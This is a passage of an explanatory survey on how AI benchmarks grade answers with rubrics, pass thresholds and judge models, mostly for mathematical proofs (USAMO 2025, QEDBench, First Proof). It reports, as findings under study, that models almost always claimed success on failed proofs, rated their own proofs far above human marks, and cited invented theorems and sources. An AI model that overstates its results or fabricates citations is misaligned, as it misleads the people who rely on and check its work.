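They describe the usual gaps as important considerations left out, competing constraints not reconciled, and answers that stop short of a full recommendation, but they do not count how often each occurred. Their main evidence that models lacked thoroughness more than knowledge is that 93.8% of the items were met by at least one of the three models. But the fact that GPT-5.4 included a point does not show that Gemini 3 Flash knew it and left it out. As on ACADREASON, the rubrics also do little to catch invented facts.

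### Tasks that failed by a single item

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined the missed items more closely. They used CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that each come with long documents. Experts invented the material, altered it or drew it from obscure sources so that a model could not rely on its training. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, met 76.0% of the 31,592 rubric items but passed only 22.6% of the tasks.

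The model missed exactly one rubric item on 281 tasks. To check that this item was the only obstacle, Zhong and colleagues deleted it from the rubric and ran the model and the judge again. After three runs, 99% of these tasks passed.

They then sorted the rubric items into two kinds. A content item tests what the answer states, such as which entry in an event log is anomalous. A specification item tests whether the answer follows a local rule about form, procedure, checks or required actions. In one example, the documents require the log to show the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is skipped, so a model that notices the gap but records it as "missing_id" fails. Of the 281 items that were the only reason a task failed, 75.3% were specification items.

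Zhong and colleagues could trace 95.5% of the specification items to the task or its documents, but a reader could infer only 23.3% of them from the user's question alone. The largest group of items, 43%, concerned validation and unusual cases, while only 1.2% concerned role, tone and style.

GPT-5.1 met slightly more of the specification items (76.7%) than of the content items (73.4%), so the single misses don't show that rules are harder for the model than facts. Specification items make up 55.4% of all items, so one would expect many of the single misses to be among them.

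Zhong and colleagues' own figures do not support their description of most failures as near-misses. The 281 tasks are only 19% of those GPT-5.1 failed. The published averages imply that it met about 64% of the items on a failed task, and so missed about six on a rubric of average length.

A further experiment suggests why models break rules they have read. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the local requirements before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair it. The pass rate rose from 22.6% to 28.1%. The model's own list covered 83% of the items it still missed, so it had usually identified the requirement but failed to meet it.

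### How the pass mark changes the result

*EverydayBench* (November 2026) uses threshold scoring with a cutoff of 85%. The table shows how much the pass rate depends on that cutoff by applying others to the same 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and agent software. A rank correlation of 1 means the systems rank in the same order as at 85%.

| Cutoff | Runs that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, medium effort | Rank correlation with the 85% cutoff |
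|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 39.0% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 27.3% | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 18.2% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0% | 0.87 |

The same work by GPT-5.5 passes 39% of the tasks at one cutoff and none at another, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff. Comparisons between models are much more reliable, since their ranking barely changes between the 75% and 90% cutoffs. At 95%, so few runs pass that the ranking becomes less stable.

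The minimum score of 3 for each component, on a scale of 1 to 5, makes little difference. Without it, only five more runs would pass at the 85% cutoff, because an answer with such a high average rarely has a very weak component.

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a ten-point scale with a strict all-or-nothing rule on engineering questions. To pass the strict rule, an answer had to cover every key point of the reference answer and contradict none of them. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model answered 350 open-ended application questions, and 195 of its answers scored at least 8 out of 10. The strict rule rejected 132 of those 195, about two thirds. The other 63 account for the model's entire strict score of 18%, so no answer that scored below 8 passed.

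Strict grading also changed which kind of question looked hardest. With partial credit, ten models averaged 56% on questions that test comprehension and 48% on questions that test recall. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the averages were 14% and 22%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reference answers for comprehension questions, which are longer and contain more key points. The change is consistent with the stable rankings on *EverydayBench*, where every system faced the same tasks, but strict scores are much less reliable for comparing topics or skills whose rubrics differ in length.

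### Getting the same question right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies strict grading over repeated attempts to tasks far below graduate level, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form families of four closely related variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every attempt.

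The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the strict family score. All five scored 100% on the lenient version, which allows for failed attempts, so they could do the tasks but not consistently. Their errors were also concentrated in certain families, because if the strict score covers four attempts at each variant, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would complete only 61% of the families.

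These failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five test models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about long written arguments. The arithmetic still applies to such arguments. Patel and colleagues scored one answer per question, and requiring a complete answer on each of several attempts should lower Sonnet 4.6's score of 49.6%, or at best leave it unchanged.

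### Should one missing item fail an answer?

The case for strict scoring is that a single omission can make a piece of work useless. In one *EverydayBench* task, a user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals. If they don't, the rest of its analysis is useless, no matter how many other requirements it met.

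Strict scores also indicate how much work is left for a person. Patel and colleagues describe answers with high partial credit as strong drafts that still need review. The reviewer doesn't know which half of the answers is complete, so they must check them all and know enough to notice what is missing. The case for strict scoring is even stronger when nobody reviews the output. Kelly and colleagues point out that people can use models in many automated or critical processes only if they are confident that the model will succeed every time.

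The main objection to strict scoring is that it treats trivial omissions like fatal ones. When a bookstore asked Claude Opus 5.5 for sourced ways to grow its newsletter, the model proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit. The page it cited supported only the public mention, but the bookstore could still use the advice. *EverydayBench* does not let any single finding of this kind fail a task, because such a finding may matter little to the work as a whole.

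A good answer could also reasonably leave out some of the requirements. One engineering question in *IndustrialKnowEval* is about why electron tubes remain appropriate for some high-power equipment. The reference answer lists several devices, including an amplifier useful for detecting stealth targets. An engineer could explain the advantages of tubes well without mentioning that amplifier.

Experienced graders disagree about what a complete answer to a business case contains. Patel and colleagues asked three people who had graded business school work to write their own rubrics for the same ten questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Fewer than half of the pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other. Because an answer that is complete under one grader's rubric could easily be incomplete under another's, Patel and colleagues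 call their complete-answer score a conservative lower bound. However, their judge was also 6.4 points more generous than the human graders on partial credit, which would tend to raise the score.

Strict scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the items that an answer meets, partial credit falls by at most two points, but on a rubric of 13.6 items the same error rate would fail 24% of the complete answers. Wang and colleagues observed a similar difference when they replaced Qwen-Plus with GPT-6 Sol as judge on questions of recall, comprehension and reasoning. Average partial credit changed by less than 4 points, while strict scores rose by 8 to 15 points.

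A lower pass mark reduces these problems, and FrontierScience, a benchmark of research tasks, accepts seven points out of ten. But a percentage cannot distinguish the missing legal check in Asheville from the unsupported store credit. To make that distinction, rubric writers would have to mark the items without which the work is unusable, fail any answer that misses one, and give partial credit for the rest. The business rubrics weight all items equally, so they don't show which ones are essential. Benchmark developers who have not marked the essential items can at least publish the verdict on every item, so that readers can apply the standard their own use requires.

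## University-level proofs marked for rigour

Mathematicians who mark proofs distinguish fatal gaps from slips of notation, whereas the business rubrics did not separate serious errors from minor ones. Until 2025, however, most mathematics benchmarks for language models checked only final answers, and the leading models matched top human competitors in final-answer contests.

### Full proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

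Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The contest is for high-school students, but it requires full proofs. The team tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added newer ones later. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four people with experience of national olympiad teams or their final selection marked the solutions, with two markers for each problem.

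Each solution could earn up to seven points. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, for any k and d, the digits of n^k in base 2n all exceed d for every large enough odd n. The graders gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for choosing a large enough n. They withheld the last point from any solution that did not prove that n^k has at most k digits.

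| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems together | Total out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The other five models averaged between 1.2 and 2.0 points. Of the 168 solutions the seven weakest models wrote, only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks. Partial credit was also close to zero, whereas on ACADREASON, models that passed nothing still met a fifth of the requirements. The four strongest models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. All of those four except Gemini 2.5 Pro were released after the problems were public, so their training data could have included solutions.

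The graders also recorded the first error in each solution under one of four headings: logic, assumption, creativity (a hopeless strategy) and algebra or arithmetic. Logic errors were the most common. On a problem about all polynomials of a certain kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking worked out one example and declared the general claim proved. o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial". Arithmetic rarely caused the failure, although the original DeepSeek-R1 once computed a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016 and so rejected a correct value in Problem 5.

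Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues found only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2. The models also graded the proofs poorly. Even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9.

The near-zero scores of early 2025 describe one generation of models, and later models did far better on this kind of test. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) treated gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as established and looked for harder problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reported that leading models scored much higher on the USA olympiad than on university-level proofs, where the best model scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems.

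### Ten ways for a proof to fail

Six problems are too few for a study of errors. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* used 200 problems, 60 at undergraduate level and the rest from middle and high school. Ten models from 2025 each attempted every problem once. A May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs, checking each for the ten failure modes listed in the table and passing it only if it found none.

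| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example | Among the four most common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation error | The proof replaces the claim with a weaker or different one | Proving "if" when the claim is "if and only if" | No |
| Over-generalisation | A few cases stand in for all | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then asserting the claim for every n | No |
| Invalid construction | The proposed object can't exist or lacks the required properties | Defining 1/x on all real numbers, including 0 | No |
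| Wrong division | The cases overlap or miss a possibility | Treating a function as always positive, always zero or always negative | No |
| Circular reasoning | The proof uses its own conclusion as a premise | Assuming B in order to prove that A implies B | No |
| Logic violation | A single step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | Subtracting one inequality from another without regard to direction | Yes |
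| Hidden assumption | A step relies on a condition that nobody has established | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous | Yes |
| Boundary neglect | The argument breaks down at an endpoint or limiting case | Calling √x differentiable on [0, 1] without checking 0 | No |
| Vague argument | Intuition or "obviously" replaces a reason | "The series converges because the terms get smaller" | Yes |
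| Incomplete proof | An essential part is absent | An induction that never proves the inductive step | Yes |

Logic violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs became more frequent as problems got harder, while hidden assumptions became slightly less so.

The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 73% and 67% of the undergraduate problems, o3 passed 38%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last with 12%. Eight of the ten models did better on undergraduate problems than on high-school ones, so university mathematics was not the main obstacle for them. Some of the school problems approach olympiad difficulty, and the geometry problems had to be solved without coordinates, which often turn geometry into routine algebra.

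These pass rates depend heavily on the judge, though the models' ranking changes much less. Averaged over the ten models, the Gemini judge passed 29% of the proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 42% of the same proofs and Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, passed 51%. The pass rate for o3 ranged from 32.5% to 63.5% depending on the judge.

People checked 240 of the Gemini judge's verdicts and agreed with most of them (the correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict. In one case, it failed a correct proof of the divisibility test for 11 because the proof used standard remainder rules that the problem had not listed.

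### One flawed proof, line by line

One of the undergraduate problems concerns two continuous functions f and g that take values between 0 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. The function f is increasing. The task is to prove that

∫f(g(x))dx ≤ ∫f(x)dx + ∫g(x)dx.

The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to prove the inequality at each x separately and then integrate. Its argument is below, with a comment on each line.

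1. **If g(x) ≤ x, then f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x) + g(x).** This is correct, because f is increasing and g(x) is never negative.
2. **If g(x) > x, then f(g(x)) ≤ 1.** This is also correct, because f never exceeds 1.
3. **In that case, f(x) + g(x) ≥ g(x) > x ≥ 0.** This is true, but it shows only that the sum is greater than x.
4. **Hence f(g(x)) ≤ 1 ≤ f(x) + g(x).** This is the unsupported claim. Nothing in the proof shows that the sum reaches 1.
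5. **The inequality holds at every x, so we can integrate both sides.** This depends on line 4, and the proof fails with it.

A counterexample to line 4 is f(t) = √t with g equal to 1/4 everywhere. At x = 0, f(g(x)) is 1/2 but f(x) + g(x) is 1/4. The inequality is false there, so the model's plan to prove it for every x cannot work, even with more justification.

The theorem is true. Let M be the largest value of f(t) − t, reached at t = c. Then f(g(x)) ≤ g(x) + M for every x, so the left-hand integral is at most ∫g(x)dx + M. Because f is increasing, ∫f(x)dx is at least (1 − c)f(c), which is at least f(c) − c = M because f(c) ≤ 1. Only one line of the model's proof was false, but fixing it required a new idea, so a strict score of zero seems fair.

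*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* labels this failure "wrong division" and "incomplete proof" because g may lie above x in some places and below it in others. But the model split the cases at each x separately, and at any single x one of the two must hold. The proof does fail, but not for the reasons given, so a judge that is accurate on pass or fail may still mislabel the failures.

### Telling models which errors to avoid

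If models make the same few kinds of error, warning them might help. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* tried three prompts. The first told the model to write a draft, check the logic of every step and rewrite until it found no errors. The second told it to avoid vague arguments and to prove any non-trivial theorem it used. The third combined both. The table shows the share of the 200 proofs that passed.

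| Model | Original prompt | Check the logic | Be rigorous | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The largest gain was 4.5 points, or nine problems, and four of the nine results were below the original score. With one attempt per problem, chance could produce differences of this size. Even with the best prompt for each school level, chosen after seeing the results, DeepSeek-R1 reaches only 42%.

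The study suggests that general warnings don't fix these failures, at least in these three models. A reminder to check the logic doesn't identify the wrong step. In the proof above, the model would have had to single out line 4 and test it with an example. The experiment did not measure how a model performs when someone points out the faulty line.

### High average scores and lower pass rates

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, released February 2026) tested five models on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields. The 48 human markers had all taken doctoral-level courses or held doctorates, and they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. They scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof passes at 0.9, which allows small gaps in the writing but none in the logic.

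Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.91 on average and passed 86.4% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.84 and passed 76.8%. Across all five models, 67.7% of the proofs passed. In analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, models often averaged about 0.88 but had lower pass rates. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that many of these proofs scored 0.75 because they were well organised but contained a subtle fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence.

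The marking scale limits how far the average score and the pass rate can diverge. If every failed proof scores 0.75 and every accepted one scores 1, an average of 0.88 means a pass rate of 52%, the lowest possible at that average. On a long rubric, a similar average could occur with a pass rate near zero.

Differences between fields were much larger. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Gemini passed 72.7% of problems, Sonnet 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.1%. In graph theory, which studies networks of points and links, Gemini passed 89.5% and Sonnet 15.8%, though Sonnet's average score in that field was 0.50.

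Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models apply standard recipes well but struggle when a proof requires building a new object. This fits Sonnet's results better than Gemini's, since Gemini did very well in graph theory. They also describe the models as retrieval engines, yet the pass rate was only about one percentage point higher on problems whose solutions they had found online. Some fields also have few problems. Graph theory has 19, and the combinatorics percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so a single combinatorics problem may be worth nine percentage points.

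In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between models on 11 graduate-level graph theory proofs. GPT-5 scored 82%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 0% with human markers. Failing all 11 proofs is still consistent with a true pass rate of up to about 24%.

The markers' comments on QEDBench include clear examples of proofs that rely on an unstated premise. In one algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. In a graph theory problem, models assumed the correspondence they were supposed to verify and overlooked the requirement that the graph be connected.

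### Judges that pass too many proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues also had seven models judge the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human markers passed 67.7%. It accepted about three quarters of the proofs that the humans had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed most closely with the humans across fields, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs they had failed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the human figure, partly because its mistakes cancelled out. Of every 1,000 proofs, the humans passed 677. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected 83 of those (12.3%) and wrongly accepted 128 of the other 323 (39.6%), for a total of 722 passes. A benchmark that used such a grader could report a nearly correct average while more than a fifth of the proofs were misjudged.

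The judges' errors also varied by field. Judges were most generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were 0.36 too high on average. A generous judge can therefore hide a model's failures in the model's weakest fields. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the human markers, who accepted standard steps that a specialist would not write out. More detailed instructions did not help. With a rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the human scores was 0.67, compared with 0.69 without it.

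A proof checker avoids the problem of lenient judges. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) required models to write graduate-level proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. The best model in March 2026 solved 33.5% of the problems. A Lean score also depends on skill at writing Lean, since a model may find a valid argument but fail to express it in code that the checker accepts.

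### Qualifying-exam proofs in July 2026

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues reported results on 245 problems they had collected, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of the qualifying exam that doctoral students in mathematics often have to pass before they begin research. They left out problems that strong models appeared to solve every time, so the scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary exam. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test in which models judged 888 proofs that experts had already marked.

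| Model | Undergraduate proofs passed | Qualifying-exam proofs passed | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 26.7% | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% |

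The open model gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, passed 20.5% of the undergraduate proofs but still scored near zero on the qualifying-exam ones, passing four of 180 attempts (2.2%). GPT-5.5 passed almost half of the same problems, so the low score reflects gpt-oss-120b's limits more than the benchmark's difficulty.

A judge model marked all these proofs. Kong and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations, and it accepts a proof only if it finds the proof correct in all eight separate readings. On 94 test proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones. These error rates are too large to ignore, but one can't simply correct the scores for them, because the test proofs were unusually hard to judge. Kong and colleagues had chosen ones on which an earlier judge gave inconsistent verdicts. If the judge accepted 15% of all flawed proofs, gpt-oss-120b could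 hardly have scored as low as 2.2%.

The experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. One model attempted a proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. It showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. The experts marked a sign error in this argument as recoverable. The fatal error was in the last step, which concluded that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so if a largest number exists, it must be 1.

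The judges are scored without this distinction. A proof counts as correct in that test only if the experts found no errors of either kind. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to reject 62% of the flawed proofs, but some of those may have contained only a notation slip. Other models were too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for a harmless omission or a matter of presentation.

A judge could also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, so Kong and colleagues scored the explanations too, giving full marks only when a judge found the errors the experts had found. Under this scoring, GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs dropped from 73.3 to 55.1. Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting flawed ones, but they were not reliably better judges overall.

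Kong and colleagues also counted the errors in failed proofs by GPT-5.5 and by Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker model with 35 billion parameters.

| Error | What the model does | GPT-5.5 (94 failures) | Intern-S2-Preview (177 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof intent | Misjudges whether the statement is true, or what it must show | 27 | 36 |
| Problem misinterpretation | Solves a different problem | 14 | 12 |
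| Unjustified assumption | Adds a condition that the problem does not grant | 10 | 16 |
| Theorem misapplication | Uses a theorem without meeting its conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Unjustified logical leap | Asserts an intermediate result that needs a proof | 13 | 41 |
| Circular reasoning | Assumes the conclusion | 4 | 11 |
| Mathematical fact error | Relies on a false formula or property | 8 | 18 |
| Computational error | Miscalculates | 1 | 11 |
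| Incomplete argument | Leaves out a case or stops early | 1 | 10 |
| Citation error | Refers to the wrong earlier step | 1 | 8 |
| Other | | 13 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 failed most often by misjudging at the start what it had to prove, and it almost never miscalculated or left a proof unfinished. In one example of such a misjudgment, a model declared a true statement false and tried to build a counterexample. Experts had checked the problem statements, but if one still contained a mistake, a correct objection to it would be counted as the same error. Intern-S2-Preview more often had a workable plan but skipped a step that needed proof.

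The weaker model's errors resemble those of the 2025 models in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, where vague and incomplete arguments were among the most common failures. The evidence that stronger models now fail mainly at strategy is still thin, because it comes from only two models and the set of categories is different.

### Invented theorems and inapplicable frameworks

Some flawed proofs are hard to catch because each step follows from the last and the mistake lies in what the model brought in from outside. *Where Deduction Breaks Down* (2026) examined such cases in research-level mathematics. Five leading models attempted each problem 100 times. The best solved at most 24% of the problems on a single attempt and 39% within three. If every problem had been equally hard for a model with a 24% success rate, three attempts would have raised its score to 56%. The smaller rise suggests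 that the successes were concentrated in certain problems and that the models failed repeatedly on others.

Expert readers identified two main failure modes. In "framework hallucination", a model adopts a theory that does not apply to the problem, or invents one, and then reasons consistently within it. In "fabricating theorems", it cites a result that doesn't exist, sometimes with made-up authors and a theorem number. Both give the argument a wrong premise, so a reader can't find the error by checking each deduction against the previous one, and has to know the field or look up the reference.

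Gemini 2.5 Pro had already relied on an invented citation at the 2025 olympiad. Problem 6 concerns people who share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into groups of neighbouring cupcakes so that every group satisfies that person, and the task is to prove that some distribution satisfies everyone. In place of a proof, the model cited a "Fair Partition Lemma" from a paper with an emoji in its title, which Petrov and colleagues could not trace. The lemma is almost the statement to be proved, but it drops the condition that the cupcakes in each group be neighbours. Without that condition the claim is false in general, since researchers on fair division have found counterexamples with as few as three people.

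This habit lasted into 2026. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents that work together on open problems, reports that a high percentage of the citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in research-level proofs were wrong in some way. Some sources existed but did not contain the result that the model attributed to them. The system includes a separate step to verify citations, because a proof could look coherent while relying on a lemma that nobody had proved.

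Human graders for *IMProofBench* (2025), another set of research-level problems, also found that models often cited results that do not exist. They judged that 10% of the solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept. Much like the models tested on the olympiad, these models almost never admitted that they were stuck. But the graders also found that the models had wide knowledge of the literature and offered ideas that could help a working mathematician, which a pass rate does not measure.

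### Noticing that a problem is flawed

A false premise can also come from the question. Mathematicians wrote new problems for Soohak, and reviewers rejected some because they contained a contradiction, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer. Son and colleagues kept 99 of the rejected problems as a test. The flaws were accidental, so they resemble the mistakes people make when they pose problems. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw instead of confidently giving an answer.

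The benchmark also has 340 sound "Challenge" problems at graduate level and above. Each has a final answer that a judge model can compare with a reference. In First Proof, by contrast, expert referees marked proofs of research problems. Each model tried every question three times.

| Model | Challenge problems, mean@3 | Flawed problems, mean@3 | Flawed problems, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
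| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model detected more than half of the flaws on average, though GLM-5 found almost three quarters of them at least once in three attempts. It must often have been able to detect a flaw, but not reliably. Qwen3-235B almost never flagged one. Its low Challenge score partly reflects how the problems were selected, because most were included only after several large open models, including Qwen3-235B itself, had failed on them.

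Models that solved more problems were not always better at spotting flawed ones. GLM-5 solved about a third as many Challenge problems as Gemini 3 Pro but noticed more flaws. A model that objected to every question would get all 99 flawed problems right, so a test of whether a model can recognise a false premise would also have to count how often it objects to a sound one. GPT-5.5's attempts at university proofs show the opposite danger, because its most common error there was to misjudge what it had to prove.

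## First Proof: unpublished research problems marked by expert referees

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so no model can have had access to the solutions. The mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams run it. It has released three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026. In October the best system solved nine problems and the worst solved none.

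### From an open experiment to a refereed test

The February batch has no official scores. *First Proof* (2026) presented it as preliminary work towards a realistic assessment method, and for a week anyone could try the problems with any AI. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much a mathematician had helped. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

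From June the organisers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch* how they chose the problems. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and agreed not to discuss the problem with an AI system, except through a service that retains no data. The contributors used that service to try their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. None of these models solved any of the ten problems chosen for the June test.

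Each system received the ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. Most entries were harnesses, programs that call a language model many times and have its work checked along the way. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs, with animal names in place of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each proof, and the organisers combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

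The first two verdicts count as a pass. Referees classed an error as minor rather than major if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were poor.

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the limit on the human proofs rose to 12 pages in October, and referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

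When wrong proofs lose marks, a system can score higher by not submitting a proof it is unsure of. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and submitting nothing scores 0. If the system is right with probability q, its expected score from submitting is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it should submit only if q is above 50%. If a wrong proof loses only half a point, the threshold falls to one third.

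### Six passes in June, nine in October

The June table counts the published verdicts.

| System, June 2026 | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
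| Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University with one independent researcher, submitted only nine proofs because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers prevented an answer to Problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved it, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so on its own. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's paper, reports six passes, while Howlett gives six or seven, explaining that some answers were borderline. The Momus team also reported technical faults in at least four calls, so Momus's score may be too low.

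Few of the June failures were near-misses. Of the 22 proofs that failed, referees rejected 19 and asked for major revisions in only three.

| System, October 2026 | Main models | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

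Siege, an entry from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Declining problems left the referees fewer proofs to read, but the proofs Siege submitted were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, of which seven out of ten were correct.

Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, scored zero. First Proof (2026) announced that every proof Humanize submitted contained major errors, and that reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The harness may have contributed to the zero, because a harness can do worse than the model inside it. MerLean, for example, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, even though it could call GPT-6 Astra. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

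Spending more produced few additional proofs. In June the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. In October GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole batch, or about $5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or $210 per correct proof, and its two additional solutions cost over $900 each. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved no problems. The gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra can't be attributed to the harness alone, because ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google.

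### A rejected proof and an accepted one

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil both attempted Problem 5 in June, with opposite results. The problem concerns a randomly moving string, fixed at height zero at both ends. If u(x, t) is its height at position x and time t, then

∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise.

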